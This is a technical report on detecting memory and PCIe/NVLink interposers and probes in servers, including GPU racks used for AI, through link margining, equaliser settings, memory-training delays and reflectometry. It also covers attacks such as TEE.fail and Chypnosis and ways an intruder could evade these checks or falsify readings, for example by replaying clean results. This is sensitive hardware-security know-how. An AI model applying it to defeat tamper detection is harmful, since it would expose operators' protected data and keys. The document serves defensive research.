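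The switch to the malicious mode may also help the defender. If it changes the electrical load on the redirected address lines, the change happens abruptly while the machine is running, so a sensor on those lines could detect it even if the interposer was already present at enrolment. A sensor on the clock line alone might not detect it.

The closest evidence is the DDR4 clock experiment, in which both interposers shifted the clock edge. But Xu and colleagues don't report the capacitance or added length of those interposers, so the results don't show whether the 2025 devices are easier or harder to detect. The TEE.fail poster gives its device's price and abilities but not its electrical load.

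Servers also differ from that test bench in their memory modules. Xu's group used a small module on which the clock line runs directly to the memory chips. Most server modules have a register, a chip that receives the clock, command and address signals and sends out fresh copies. A sensor in the processor can measure those lines only as far as the register. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers solder the TEE.fail interposer to the memory module. The sensor would not reach a tap on the copied signals beyond the register, but it might reach one on the data lines.

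The sensor would also have to cover every memory channel. TEE.fail observes only one channel, but Intel requires at least eight DDR5 modules, or 16 channels, to enable TDX and SGX. The attacker can choose which channel to tap, so a sensor covering only 15 of them would leave one open to attack.

Who controls the enrolment may matter more than sensitivity. In many of the blockchain systems that TEE.fail broke, the likely attacker is the machine's own operator, who can fit an interposer before enrolling the bus, or report a repair and enrol it again. A remote customer would need a reference from someone else, such as the server's manufacturer, and a reference for a whole model has to allow for differences between boards. A check that loose would probably miss a probe that loads the bus only lightly, though it might catch a full interposer. The problem is easier for a company that owns its servers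 and worries about visiting technicians, because it can enrol the machines itself and keep the references out of the technicians' reach.

A remote customer also needs to know that the measurement is not a recording of an earlier, clean one. For sensors inside a chip package, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues propose that the verifier pick a random combination of current sources, sensors and test frequencies for each check. Every combination produces a different response, so an old recording would fail, but someone has to record the correct responses in advance, while the hardware is still trustworthy. A bus sensor could similarly vary its sampling points or test pulses, though a single trace offers much less variety.

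The alarm must then trigger a response that works. Cetin and colleagues describe an attack, Chypnosis, that rapidly cuts the supply voltage to stop a chip's clock before the chip can erase its secrets. An intruder who expected a bus sensor could try to disable the response this way before touching the bus. Circuits that erase data without waiting for a clock edge are a partial defence, though a later attack upset the timing of one such design by cooling the chip.

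As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of any sensor against the interposers from Battering RAM, WireTap or TEE.fail. Secrecy may be part of the reason, as *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) says academic work on tamper detection is scarce partly because companies keep their designs secret. Cost is not the obstacle, since the Battering RAM and TEE.fail teams have released their designs and the cheaper of the two devices costs under 50 euros. A convincing test would use registered server modules, refit the same module many times without an interposer as a control, and run long enough to count false alarms.

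## What the link diagnostics in existing servers can reveal

Nearly every detector described so far needs a new circuit or a bench instrument. But servers already measure the quality of their own fast links, because the chips at each end have to adjust to the copper between them and operators want a warning before a link fails. Facebook (2021) built a system to detect and repair faults among the millions of PCIe components in its data centres. Engineers designed these measurements to find faults, but they might also reveal an interposer or a tap at almost no extra cost.

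### Measuring a lane's margin

When an oscilloscope draws many bits on top of one another, the curves leave an opening in the middle called the eye. A receiver normally samples the voltage near the centre of the eye. Lane margining measures how far the sampling point can move, in time or in voltage, before the receiver starts to misread bits.

Software runs the test by writing commands to a control register in each PCIe port, according to Efinix's *RX Lane Margining*. A command selects a receiver, a direction and a number of steps. The receiver shifts its sampling point by that amount, counts errors for a set time and reports the count. If the count is within the limit, the software tries one step further. The last step that passes is the margin in that direction. Horner (2016), in *PCI Express 4.0 Lane Margining and its Advantages*, adds that chip designers choose the step size and the method,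 and that some receivers add timing noise to the data instead of moving the sampling point.

Every port that supports 16 gigatransfers per second (GT/s) or more, including those on retimers, must offer margining, according to PCI Utilities' *pcilmr*, the manual for a free Linux tool. Timing margining is required at all these speeds. Voltage margining is optional at 16 GT/s and required at 32 GT/s and above.

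The tool, pcilmr, finds the links that are running fast enough and tests their lanes one at a time at each receiver. It moves the sampling point left, right, up and down, and joins the four limits into a rhombus that approximates the eye. By default it spends one second on each step and allows four errors. At 32 GT/s, its minimum eye is 9.375 picoseconds wide, which is 30% of a bit period, and 15 millivolts high.

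The tool handles links at 16 and 32 GT/s, while Intel's *PCI Express (PCIe) Lane Margin Tool (LMT) for PCIe 4.0, 5.0, 6.0* also covers 64 GT/s. At 64 GT/s, the signal has four voltage levels and therefore three smaller eyes, one above another. *PCIe Lane Margining* (mrana, 2022), on the blog of the chip-design company Cadence, explains that a single command moves the sampling point in all three eyes at once, so the software's procedure stays the same.

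If a receiver passes 10 steps to each side and 20 steps up and down, pcilmr takes about a minute to test one lane at that receiver. A full test of sixteen lanes with a receiver at each end therefore takes about half an hour, and an eavesdropper could attach and remove a probe between two tests of the same lane.

The test can also disturb the link. Some receivers have a spare sampler for margining, so the real data continue undisturbed. Intel (2025) warns that one of its FPGA interfaces has no spare, so margining can cause uncorrectable errors and make the link interrupt its traffic to recover. pcilmr's developers found that devices returned to normal after their tests, but they still ask users of some Intel servers to switch off features that react to errors, such as automatic re-equalisation. An operator would probably want to test a server when it has no important work.

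### How a tap would change the margin

A reflectometer can locate a tap by the arrival time of its echo, but a margin reading describes the whole path from transmitter to receiver. A loss of 1 decibel therefore gives much the same reading whether it occurs 2 cm or 20 cm along the trace. A retimer divides the path into segments with separate readings, which give a rough location at best. A tap on the pair of traces that carries data from the processor to a GPU mainly affects the reading at the GPU.

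Lane margining also cannot detect delay, which is the most dependable sign of an interposer. A PCIe receiver times its sampling from the edges of the incoming data, so if the data arrive later, it samples later. A matched 10 mm interposer adds 67 picoseconds of delay, more than two bits at 32 GT/s, but that delay alone would not change the eye.

The interposer's loss affects the eye but can be small. At 0.3 decibels per centimetre, 10 mm of extra copper adds 0.3 decibels of loss, plus whatever the additional contacts lose. A 20 cm trace of the same kind already loses 6 decibels, so if warming increased that loss by 5%, the effect would be as large as that of the extra copper.

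A capacitive tap is easier to detect on a fast link. If the eavesdropper loads both traces of a pair equally, the loss in decibels at frequency f is

Loss = 10·log₁₀[1 + (π·f·C·Z0)²]

where C is the capacitance added to each trace and Z0 is the trace's impedance. The fastest alternation of ones and zeros has a frequency of half the transfer rate. At that frequency, 0.5 picofarads (pF) on each 50-ohm trace costs about 1.4 decibels at 16 GT/s and 4.1 decibels at 32 GT/s. A tip with only 0.05 pF costs less than 0.1 decibels even at the higher speed.

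A loss that small may not move the margin by one step, but the error count at a fixed step is more sensitive. Suppose the random timing noise is 0.5 picoseconds and the sampling point is five standard deviations from the edge of the eye. If the edge moves 0.05 picoseconds closer, the error rate rises by about two thirds, so a typical count of 30 becomes 50. Xu and colleagues' clock detector uses noise in a similar way to measure small shifts. Software could do the same with margining counts, but a slight change in temperature would alter the counts just as much.

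### Equaliser settings, link speed and corrected errors

Adaptive equalisation may hide a tap from a margin test. Fast links boost high frequencies to make up for losses in the trace. During training, the receiver can request one of 11 preset signal shapes (P0 to P10) or finer adjustments from the transmitter, as Teledyne LeCroy's *Debugging PCIe Dynamic Link Behaviors* explains. The receiver then adjusts its own amplifier and subtracts the interference left by earlier bits.

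If a tap removes 4 decibels at high frequencies and the equaliser adds 4 decibels back, the margin may return almost to its old value, though probably not completely, because the extra boost also amplifies noise. But the equaliser settings will have changed, so a detector should read them together with the margin. Some hardware already reports both kinds of information. Credo advertises PCIe 6.0 retimers that adapt continuously and report their equaliser settings, signal-to-noise ratio, error rate and temperature.

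The settings also change for reasons unrelated to tampering. In Teledyne LeCroy's *Debugging Dynamic Link Behaviors with CrossSync PHY for PCIe*, one lane settled on preset P10 and another on P6, apparently because of a logic fault. Bassman (2020), in *System and method to monitor component wear on high speed serial interfaces*, proposes detecting worn components by looking for lanes whose settings differ from the most common ones. Management software may also change the settings on purpose. *PCIe Gen4 Standards Margin Assisted Outer Layer Equalization for Cross Lane Optimization* describes a scheme that weakens the signal on lanes with plenty of margin to reduce interference on lanes with little. A tamper detector on such a machine would have to account for every adjustment.

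If the equaliser cannot make up for a poor interposer, the link may fall back to a lower speed or use fewer lanes. This is easy to check, but the check has to read the link's status directly, because some servers may not log a downgraded link, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support note. The check could also expose an attacker who saves money by using an interposer that is too narrow. SerialTek (2024) sells slot interposers in several widths, and a narrow one in a sixteen-lane slot would leave some lanes unconnected. The check would not detect a good interposer of the right width.

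The count of corrected errors is a poor indicator of a tap on a healthy link, because the error rate depends steeply on the margin. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the sampling point at 32 GT/s is ten standard deviations from an error. One lane would then average one error every 130,000 years. A tap that reduced the distance to nine standard deviations would shorten the interval to about nine years, and the operator would still see a count of zero. If the distance fell from eight to seven, the interval would drop from 14 hours to 24 seconds. The count therefore reveals a small tap only on a lane that was already weak. It may be more useful for detecting the burst of errors caused when someone touches a probe to a running link.

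### Delays found by memory training

Memory training is more promising for detecting interposers because it measures delay. At startup, the memory controller tries different timings for the data lines and strobes until it can read and write reliably, then keeps settings near the middle of the working range. One setting determines how long the controller waits for data after sending a read command.

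The command crosses an interposer on its way to the module, and the data cross it again on the way back. A 10 mm interposer therefore adds about 133 picoseconds to the controller's wait for data, even if it delays every line equally. On a DDR5 bus running at 4,800 million transfers per second, a controller that adjusts its timing in sixty-fourths of a clock cycle would have to lengthen that wait by about 20 steps. A 0.5 pF tap on one data line would change that line's own timing setting by about two steps.

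Training also lets the interposer work unnoticed if it is already in the slot at startup. The controller sets timings that suit the longer path, so the machine starts normally and only the stored timings show the extra length.

Some firmware doesn't repeat the measurement at every startup. coreboot's *Sandy Bridge Raminit*, which describes open-source firmware for an older Intel platform, says the firmware saves training results in writable flash memory to make later startups faster. It trains again if a checksum shows that a memory module has changed. An interposer that passes through the module's identity data would leave the checksum the same, so the firmware would reuse the old timings. These might fail and crash the machine, or they might still work, in which case there would be no new measurement to compare. A tamper check would have to force full training at every startup and store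 the reference where an attacker couldn't rewrite it. The firmware maker would also have to make the timings available, since no standard tool reads them the way pcilmr reads PCIe margins.

The memory's speed is another possible clue. According to Kaspersky, WireTap slowed the memory module down because its logic analyser was too old to record DDR4 traffic at full speed. Checking the configured speed could have caught that set-up, but not an attacker with a faster analyser.

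The table lists the changes to expect from two kinds of interposer. A passive interposer passes the original signal through, while an active one receives it and sends out a fresh copy, as a retimer does. SerialTek, which sells the passive kind, warns engineers that active interposers can hide or correct faults in the link under test.

| Reading | Passive interposer or tap | Active interposer | Harmless causes |
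|---|---|---|---|
| Lane margin | Smaller, unless the equaliser compensates | Different, possibly larger | Temperature, humidity, a reseated card |
| Equaliser settings | More high-frequency boost | New settings at both ends | Wear, faulty logic, deliberate tuning |
| Speed and width | Lower if the signal is poor | Usually the same | Dirty contacts, power saving |
| Corrected errors | More on a weak lane | Possibly fewer | A failing connector |
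| Memory read delay | Longer | Longer still | A different module, temperature |

A fresh signal can improve the margin, so a detector should also treat an unexplained improvement as suspicious. A standard retimer identifies itself during link training and adds receivers that pcilmr can test, but an attacker's device could omit that identification.

### Repeatability and the missing trial

A tamper sensor needs a stable reference, but margining results depend partly on how the software takes the measurements. The pcilmr developers found that testing several lanes at once gave different results from testing them one by one. On one generation of Intel processors, pcilmr has to treat a reading in one direction as the whole eye instead of half of it. Intel's FPGA tool reports only the smaller of the left and right margins, so a tap that slightly narrowed the wider side would leave the reported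 figure unchanged.

The measured margin also depends on how many bits are tested, because a short test misses rare errors and makes the eye look wider. Microchip's *PCIe RX Lane Margining* describes a device that collects 32,000 samples by default, whereas a lane at 32 GT/s carries 32 billion bits in one second. With 0.5 picoseconds of random timing noise and a limit of four errors, the 32,000-sample test would show over a picosecond more margin on each side than a one-second test.

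Manufacturers' pass marks are not much help as references, because they are meant to show whether a link is reliable, and a link with an interposer can be reliable. They can also change or be wrong. Intel notes that its margin masks for the E810 Ethernet controller may change as the product and the test tool mature. Altera's *Why am I seeing the below mask error for R-Tile Avalon Streaming* tells users to correct the reference values in some versions of its software, because those versions could wrongly report a lane as below the mask.

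Boards also differ in layer thickness, trace width and spacing, both between manufacturers and between batches from the same manufacturer, according to Horner, who adds that humidity and temperature change the signal further. But no one appears to have published how much PCIe margins vary between repeated tests on one server or among servers of the same model.

The closest large study, Zhang, Panwar and colleagues' *Quantifying Server Memory Frequency Margin and Using It to Improve Performance*, tested how far 119 DDR4 server memory modules could exceed their rated speed, in steps of 200 million transfers per second. Among modules from the three largest brands with nine chips per rank (a group of chips that works in lockstep), the margin had a standard deviation of 124 million transfers per second. Near 4,000 million transfers per second, that is about 8 picoseconds in the duration of the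 shortest usable bit. The spread was about twice as large for modules with 18 chips per rank.

Every module gave the same result with a second processor of the same model, which is encouraging for repeatability, although steps of 200 million transfers per second would hide small differences. The test machine seemed unable to run memory faster than 4,000 million transfers per second, which probably made the spread look smaller. The study did not measure training delays, so it gives only a rough idea of how much variation a reference for a whole model would have to allow.

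*Snoop detection on calibrated bus* (Billau, Gravrok and colleagues, 2014), a patent now assigned to Lenovo, proposes using a bus's calibration settings to detect tampering. The bus is first calibrated at the factory at many combinations of temperature and supply voltage, and the chip stores the resulting settings in electronic fuses, which an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Each time the bus recalibrates, a circuit called the coefficient watchdog compares the new setting with those recorded under similar conditions and raises an alarm if none matches. The allowed range can widen as the hardware ages.

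A link can recalibrate at startup, at regular intervals or when errors increase. On a bus with a spare lane, the lanes can take turns as the spare, so each recalibrates while the others carry data. In the patent's example, each of nine lanes takes a half-second turn, so the watchdog checks the whole bus every 4.5 seconds.

Some of the proposed settings would reveal taps better than others. The patent describes adjusting the driver's impedance, and possibly the receiver's termination, to match a precision resistor. A probe on the bus would hardly affect that comparison. The sampling time and the signal boost depend on the line, but an interposer that delayed the clock and data equally might leave the sampling time unchanged. Billau and colleagues give no test results.

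As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether margins, equaliser settings or training delays can reveal tampering. The equipment for such a test is on sale. Teledyne LeCroy's *PCI Express 6.0* product page lists interposers for cards and cables, and probes that connect directly to the traces of a PCIe 5.0 link.

In a good trial, researchers would first record every reading many times on several servers of one model, at different temperatures and with different firmware versions. They would remove and refit the cards and memory modules without an interposer, then repeat the measurements with passive interposers, active interposers and light probes. They should set the alarm threshold on some servers and test it on others. For memory, they would need firmware that runs full memory training at each startup and reports the delays.

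Testers would need about 3,000 checks of untampered links without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 0.1% of checks. At half an hour per check, that would take about two months on one link, or roughly a day on 60 links. An operator who checked a million links every day would need a much lower false alarm rate, and therefore a much longer trial.

### Who reports the reading

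A margin reading passes through software before anyone can act on it. The pcilmr tool runs with full administrator rights on the host, so an intruder with the same rights could replace its output with a clean result saved earlier. The device at the far end must also be trustworthy. In Microchip's design, the device's own management code runs the capture and supplies the error count, so a compromised device could return any number.

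An active interposer could change the replies before they reach the host. PCIe's optional link encryption would protect readings from the far device, which travel in packets, but not readings from a retimer, because the host communicates with retimers through short control sequences outside those packets.

The processor's own receiver is the safest place to measure, because its reading doesn't have to cross the suspect link. A processor maker could build in the comparison and include the result in the machine's attestation. Current attestation does not check the wiring this way. An attacker with a key like the one Chuang and colleagues extracted in TEE.fail could sign a false margin reading, so the processor would have to check the bus before using its keys, and refuse to use them if the check failed.

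Operators can also collect readings without going through the host's operating system. Astera Labs describes sending link data from its retimers and switches to the baseboard management controller through OpenBMC, open-source firmware for these controllers, and Redfish, a standard management interface. Those readings would be harder to falsify for an intruder who controlled only the operating system. Someone with physical access might attack the controller instead, for example by altering its firmware through the SPI connection. The readings are also of little use to a remote customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator controls both the host and the controller.

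## Whether the links in GPU servers can be monitored this way

Servers that train and run large AI models contain memory buses and PCIe links like those in other servers, plus much faster links between their GPUs. Nobody appears to have published a test of a tap detector on these faster links, so any judgement about them has to rest on their electrical properties and on results from slower links. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer that NVIDIA lists as in full production, is a good example because it contains nearly every kind of path that matters.

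### The electrical paths in a current rack

The rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, which supply the GPUs with data and instructions. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe a main board that carries two GPUs, one Vera processor and eight removable modules of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory. Each Vera processor has 1,024 data lines to its modules, each running at 9.6 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Smaller servers with eight GPUs usually have conventional processors and DDR5 modules instead.

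A short link on the same board, NVLink-C2C, connects the processor to its GPUs. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives its bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. According to Lockwood, the version on the previous processor, Grace, used single traces instead of differential pairs. It had ten links with nine data traces in each direction, and each trace ran at 40 Gb/s.

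PCIe 6 connects the processor to the network adapters at the front of the tray. The signal leaves the main board through a connector, crosses an upright board called the midplane, and passes through a second connector to a long, narrow adapter board. Chu and colleagues give the length of the whole route as about 500 mm. Racks of the earlier GB200 generation use PCIe 5 for this link, over a shorter distance.

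The GPUs exchange data through NVLink 6. NVIDIA lists 36 links and 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, twice the figures for the previous generation. The signals cross the GPU's board, a connector and a backplane of about 5,000 copper cables before they reach one of nine switch trays. Each GPU uses 72 differential pairs, which gives 5,184 pairs for the rack, consistent with the cable count. NVIDIA kept the same number of pairs as in the previous generation and doubled the bandwidth by sending data both ways along every pair at the same time.

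Two other paths carry much of the data. One connects the GPU's silicon to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM4) in the same package. The stacks transfer a total of 22 terabytes per second at 10.8 Gb/s per line, which implies about 16,000 data lines. The other path is optical fibre, which carries most long connections outside the rack.

The table compares these paths with Li and colleagues' TinyPAD, the fastest tap detector anyone has tested, which worked at 8 Gb/s per lane. The last column compares symbol rates, assuming the TinyPAD test used two-level signals. A four-level signal carries two bits in each symbol, so its symbol rate is half its data rate.

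| Path | Data rate per line, each way | Data lines | Voltage levels | Symbol rate relative to the tested detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera memory (LPDDR5X) | 9.6 Gb/s | 1,024 per processor | 2 | 1.2 times |
| HBM4, inside the package | 10.8 Gb/s | about 16,000 per GPU | 2 | 1.4 times |
| PCIe 5, sixteen lanes | 32 Gb/s | 32 pairs | 2 | 4 times |
| PCIe 6, sixteen lanes | 64 Gb/s | 32 pairs | 4 | 4 times |
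| NVLink-C2C on Grace | 40 Gb/s | 180 per processor | 2 | 5 times |
| NVLink 6 | 224 Gb/s, including overhead | 72 pairs per GPU | 4 | 14 times |

### Loss and overlapping echoes

A sensor at one end of the PCIe 6 path would have difficulty detecting a tap near the other end. If the boards lose 0.3 decibels per centimetre, an echo from 50 cm away loses 30 decibels on the round trip, which leaves 3% of its voltage. A 0.2 picofarad (pF) tap beside the transmitter reflects about a quarter of a 20-picosecond edge, but the same tap at the far end would return less than 1%. With a sensor at each end, no tap would be more than 25 cm from a sensor, and the weakest echo would be about 4% of the edge.

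Better materials reduce this loss. The new boards have smoother copper, and NVIDIA initially chose quartz cloth instead of glass cloth for the midplane and adapter boards. Chu and colleagues report that the company was considering returning to glass because quartz is expensive and hard to process. If both versions reach customers, two racks of the same model could have noticeably different echo patterns, so a reference for the whole model would have to allow for both.

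Some links have a retimer, which ends one electrical line and starts another. Echoes then travel a shorter distance, but a sensor on one side of the retimer can't detect a tap on the other side. The retimer would need its own sensors and a secure way to send their results, and an attacker might replace it. Adding one retimer to a sixteen-lane link also raises the number of receiver inputs from 32 to 64.

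The capacitors in series with PCIe lines are less of an obstacle. A typical 220-nanofarad capacitor, with 50 ohms at each end of its trace, takes about 22 microseconds to charge. An echo travels 50 cm and back in under 7 nanoseconds, so the measurement ends long before the capacitor charges enough to affect it. The capacitor's solder pads do add a small echo, and they give an attacker exposed copper to probe.

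Connectors and vias cause larger echoes, which change whenever a technician removes and refits a board. Vera Rubin racks make boards easy to remove and refit. Each switch tray connects to 576 NVLink pairs and each compute tray to 288, so replacing one tray would mean enrolling hundreds of lines again.

Four-level signalling was adopted to reduce signal loss. At 64 gigatransfers per second, a two-level signal would alternate at up to 32 GHz, where the loss reaches 70 decibels according to mrana. Using four levels halves that frequency, but it also produces edges of several heights, which a reflectometer has to sort. Xu and colleagues argue that their DIVOT detector could still use these edges because a given transition has the same shape every time, though they tested it only with two levels.

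The detector would need to pick out one kind of transition, such as a fall from the highest level to the lowest. In random data, one in 16 pairs of neighbouring symbols is such a fall, compared with one in four for a two-level signal. But PCIe 6 sends 32 billion symbols a second, so it would still produce about 2 billion of these falls each second, roughly 50 times as many usable edges as the DIVOT prototype had.

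The larger problem is that echoes overlap. While an echo travels 50 cm and back, the transmitter sends more than 200 further symbols, all of which produce their own echoes. If these unwanted echoes are typically 5% of the signal, averaging 250,000 edges would reduce them to 0.01% and take about 125 microseconds on PCIe 6. Measuring 1,000 points along the line one at a time would then take an eighth of a second. That is fast enough to detect an interposer or a probe left in place, but far too slow to protect a key crossing the link at that moment. Because the transmitter has a record of what it sent, a more complex circuit could subtract the known echoes and finish sooner.

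### A load that the link can tolerate

A sensor connected to a pin adds capacitance, as a probe does. DIVOT keeps its input capacitance low partly by omitting a sample-and-hold circuit, which stores a voltage on a small capacitor while a converter reads it. On the fastest links, even a very small added capacitance matters. The table gives the loss that added capacitance causes at each signal's fastest alternation, calculated for 50-ohm traces with matched ends. For differential pairs, the capacitance is the amount added to each trace.

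| Added capacitance | LPDDR5X, 4.8 GHz | PCIe 5 or 6, 16 GHz | NVLink 6, 56 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 pF | under 0.01 dB | 0.01 dB | 0.1 dB |
| 0.05 pF | under 0.01 dB | 0.07 dB | 0.8 dB |
| 0.2 pF | 0.1 dB | 1.0 dB | 6.1 dB |
| 0.5 pF | 0.6 dB | 4.1 dB | 13.1 dB |

A sensor with an input capacitance of 0.05 pF would hardly disturb the memory or PCIe lines. On NVLink 6, sensors at both ends would add a total of 1.5 decibels of loss, and Chu and colleagues note that NVLink 6 tolerates much less loss than its predecessor because signals travel both ways at once. Building the sensor into the receiver's existing input circuit could add almost no loss, but this is only practical for the company that designs the transceiver.

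The same sensitivity makes eavesdropping difficult. A 0.5 pF probe on each trace of an NVLink pair would leave only about a fifth of the signal voltage at 56 GHz, and the link would probably fail. On the memory bus, the same probe would remove 6% of the voltage, which the receiver may well tolerate.

A failed link is a poor sign of tampering, however, because links in these racks also fail for ordinary reasons. Chu and colleagues say that packing so many cables into the previous generation's backplane caused significant reliability problems at scale. An operator who finds one dead pair among 5,184 will suspect a bad contact well before tampering.

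### Receivers that already cancel echoes

In older links, including PCIe and the previous NVLink, each pair carries data in one direction. The receiver measures the signal after it has crossed the whole line. Echoes return to the transmitter, which normally has no circuit for measuring them, so a maker would have to add one.

NVLink 6 is different because each end transmits and receives on the same pair, so the two outgoing signals add together on the wire. To recover the incoming signal, a circuit in the receiver called a hybrid subtracts a copy of what its own end is sending. Chu and colleagues warn that a slight error in the timing of the copy can break the link. For tap detection, the receiver is already where a reflectometer would be, and it has a high-speed input and a local copy of the outgoing signal.

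Suppose a line that carries signals in both directions at once loses 20 decibels, so the incoming signal arrives with a tenth of its original voltage. By a rough calculation, if a tap caused an unexpected echo of 1% of the outgoing signal, the echo would narrow each of the three gaps between the incoming signal's four levels by up to 30%. On a one-way link, the same echo would return to the transmitter and do no direct harm.

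An eavesdropper's resistive tip with 0.05 pF of stray capacitance would be too small a load for PACTOR or TinyPAD to detect, but it would reflect about 12% of a 10-picosecond edge. If the tip touched an NVLink 6 pair close to a chip, its echo could be larger than the incoming signal. The link would then fail unless the receiver adjusted to cancel the new echo, and that adjustment would be evidence that the line had changed.

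The receiver must deal with connector echoes, but NVIDIA does not appear to have published how. Tech Design Forum's *Nvidia proposes split-level link for chiplet interconnect* describes an earlier two-way link that the company designed for chiplets. It imitates the line with a small network of resistors and capacitors, which a training process tunes at startup. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reported low error rates and under a picosecond of timing variation over a 1.2 mm channel that the team built in a spare area of a production chip. The tuned values describe the line's electrical load, so a large change in them between startups could reveal tampering.

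Monitoring a metre of cable this way is much harder than monitoring 1.2 mm of wire. An echo from the far end takes about 10 nanoseconds to return, during which NVLink 6 sends over 1,000 symbols. A circuit that cancelled echoes at all those delays would be large, so designers may cover only the chip's surroundings and perhaps the connectors. A tap on the cable between the connectors would then not change the canceller's settings. Cancellers that adapt continuously would also adjust to a tap, so their settings would need a limit on how far they can drift, as any updated reference does.

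Receivers for other fast links already contain the most demanding part of a reflectometer, a fast analog-to-digital converter. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unveils 7 bit, 175GS/s massively time-interleaved slope-ADC* (2026) describes a converter for wired links that takes 175 billion samples a second. That is one sample every 5.7 picoseconds, which corresponds to 0.43 mm of trace in a reflection measurement. The converter measures 0.25 mm by 0.25 mm and uses 2.2 picojoules per sample, or about 0.4 watts at full speed.

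Fitting a converter to each of a GPU's 72 NVLink pairs purely for security would take about 28 watts and 4.5 square millimetres of silicon. The power is only about 1% of the GPU's maximum, but a chip maker would be reluctant to use it for a rarely needed alarm. Reusing a converter that the receiver needs anyway would add far less power and silicon.

### From a few lanes to thousands

By symbol rate alone, the tested detector is close to the speed of processor memory. PCIe 5 and 6 are four times as fast as the detector, and NVLink 6 is 14 times as fast. By bit rate, NVLink 6 is 28 times as fast in each direction on one pair, or 56 times counting both directions.

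These ratios overstate how much more sensitive a detector would have to be. A 0.2 pF tap adds the same 5-picosecond delay at any data rate, so the delay's share of each bit or symbol grows from 4% in the 8 Gb/s test to 16% on PCIe 6 and more than half on NVLink 6. The engineering problem is to measure this delay without loading the pin, as signal edges get closer together at higher data rates.

The detector doesn't always have to work at the link's full speed either. PCIe links start at 2.5 gigatransfers per second and move to higher speeds during training. A maker could check the line at startup, at a speed detectors have already handled, and catch an interposer fitted while the power was off. The maker would need another method to detect a probe attached later.

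The number of lines is a harder problem than their speed. The Columbia group's earlier detector, PACTOR, monitored a link with four channels. One Vera processor has 1,024 memory data lines, not counting clocks and commands. At 166 square micrometres each, TinyPAD sensors for all of them would take up only 0.17 square millimetres. But the rack has 36,864 such lines, and if the sensor on each one gave a false alarm once every 12 years, the operator would get more than eight a day.

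PCIe spreads successive bytes across its lanes, so an eavesdropper who taps one lane of sixteen records only every sixteenth byte. Someone who wants complete messages has to load all the lanes in one direction, and a full interposer loads all the lanes in both directions. The detector could therefore require similar changes on several lanes before raising an alarm, which would remove many false alarms caused by a single poor contact. Temperature changes could still cause false alarms because they affect many lanes together, and the rule would miss an attacker who was satisfied with fragments.

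Liquid cooling may help with drift. The Vera Rubin compute tray has no fans, which removes one source of the vibration that raised DIVOT's error rate. Coolant also carries heat away more evenly than moving air, although board temperatures will still change with the workload. A single cold plate covers the GPUs, processor and memory modules on each main board. An attacker would probably have to take the tray out of service to reach those parts, so checking them at startup would be especially useful.

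### What a laboratory instrument can resolve inside a package

NVIDIA already uses reflectometry on GPUs, though to find faults rather than probes. *Incorporating Time-Domain Reflectometry in Chip-Level Failure Analysis Workflow*, a 2023 NVIDIA paper by Liao, Giang and colleagues, describes six investigations with a commercial instrument that sends extremely short electrical pulses into a chip's pins. The pulses contain frequencies reaching into the terahertz range, and a laser generates and samples them, which gives much finer resolution than an ordinary reflectometer. The engineers compare the failing pin with the same pin on a good chip and on a bare package.

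One returned GPU had a silicon interposer between the chip and its package base. The reflection showed that the break lay beyond the interposer, probably on the chip. When the engineers removed the chip, they found damage from excess voltage or current at the failing pins. In another case, the reflection came from just before the end of the package wiring, and a three-dimensional X-ray showed a line across the solder bump there. Cutting through the bump confirmed that the line was a crack.

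The case most relevant to tampering involved GPUs that passed every factory test but sometimes failed in use. Their echoes arrived at the normal times but had slightly different heights. The cause was a different material in the package base. This is good evidence that a bench reflectometer can detect a substituted material that functional tests miss, although the engineers already knew the GPUs were failing and had a good unit for comparison.

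Measurements with the instrument also showed that a reference is difficult to predict. Engineers measured how much later the end of the line appeared on a complete chip than on a bare package. They expected a similar difference for every pin, but it was 60 picoseconds for one type of pin, 30 for another and 75 for a third. Liao and colleagues attribute this variation to the design and layout of the silicon behind each pin. A reference taken from one type of pin would therefore not suit another, even on the same chip.

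None of the six cases involved a probe or a tap. The engineers worked on individual chips in a laboratory and chose which pins to measure, so the results don't show that a sensor could do the same in a running server. Liao and colleagues now use the method as the first non-destructive electrical test in their investigations, and want to make it available to the companies that manufacture and package the chips. The same equipment could be useful in the supply chain, for comparing samples of incoming GPUs with a trusted one.

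### The most suitable paths

Processor memory is the best place to start. Its lines are short, run only slightly faster than those in the Columbia test, and end at removable modules where an attacker can fit an interposer. Unlike most DDR5 server modules, LPDDR5X modules normally have no register chip, so a sensor in the processor could monitor the command lines as well as the data lines all the way to the memory chips.

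PCIe would be the next choice, with sensors at both ends because of signal loss. NVLink 6 may eventually be easier to protect than its speed suggests, if NVIDIA can read the echo settings from circuits that the link already needs. NVLink-C2C is harder to judge because its short traces return strong echoes, but an attacker would struggle to reach those traces between large chips under a cold plate.

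High-bandwidth memory needs a different kind of protection. An attacker would have to open the GPU package to reach the memory's fine wires, so detecting damage to the package makes more sense than putting a reflectometer on each of 16,000 lines. Sensors on the chip might help. Khalaj Monfared and colleagues experimented with this approach using neighbouring chiplets, but their experiments did not include a physical probe.

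Optical fibre has no electrical impedance to measure. An eavesdropper can bend a fibre until a little light escapes, and taking 1% of the light lowers the received power by only 0.04 decibels. Operators can watch for a drop in power, or send light pulses down the fibre and time their echoes. The electrical path on either side of the fibre remains exposed to probes. NVIDIA's newer network switches shorten this electrical path by placing the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, which removes the separate transceivers and their retimers.

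### Encryption and what it leaves exposed

NVIDIA protects these links against taps mainly by encrypting them. Aubrey lists encryption for NVLink, NVLink-C2C and PCIe, and says that protected workloads run at close to normal speed. If that is true, there is less reason to leave strong protection off until a sensor detects an attack, as *Physical Attack Detection and On-Demand Protection for Hardware Security* proposes.

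PCIe's encryption also detects altered, missing and repeated packets. An interposer could still interrupt the link or record the timing and amount of traffic, which might reveal a training run's pattern of activity. Aubrey does not say whether NVLink encryption makes the same checks, so it is unclear how well that encryption would resist a device that replays old traffic.

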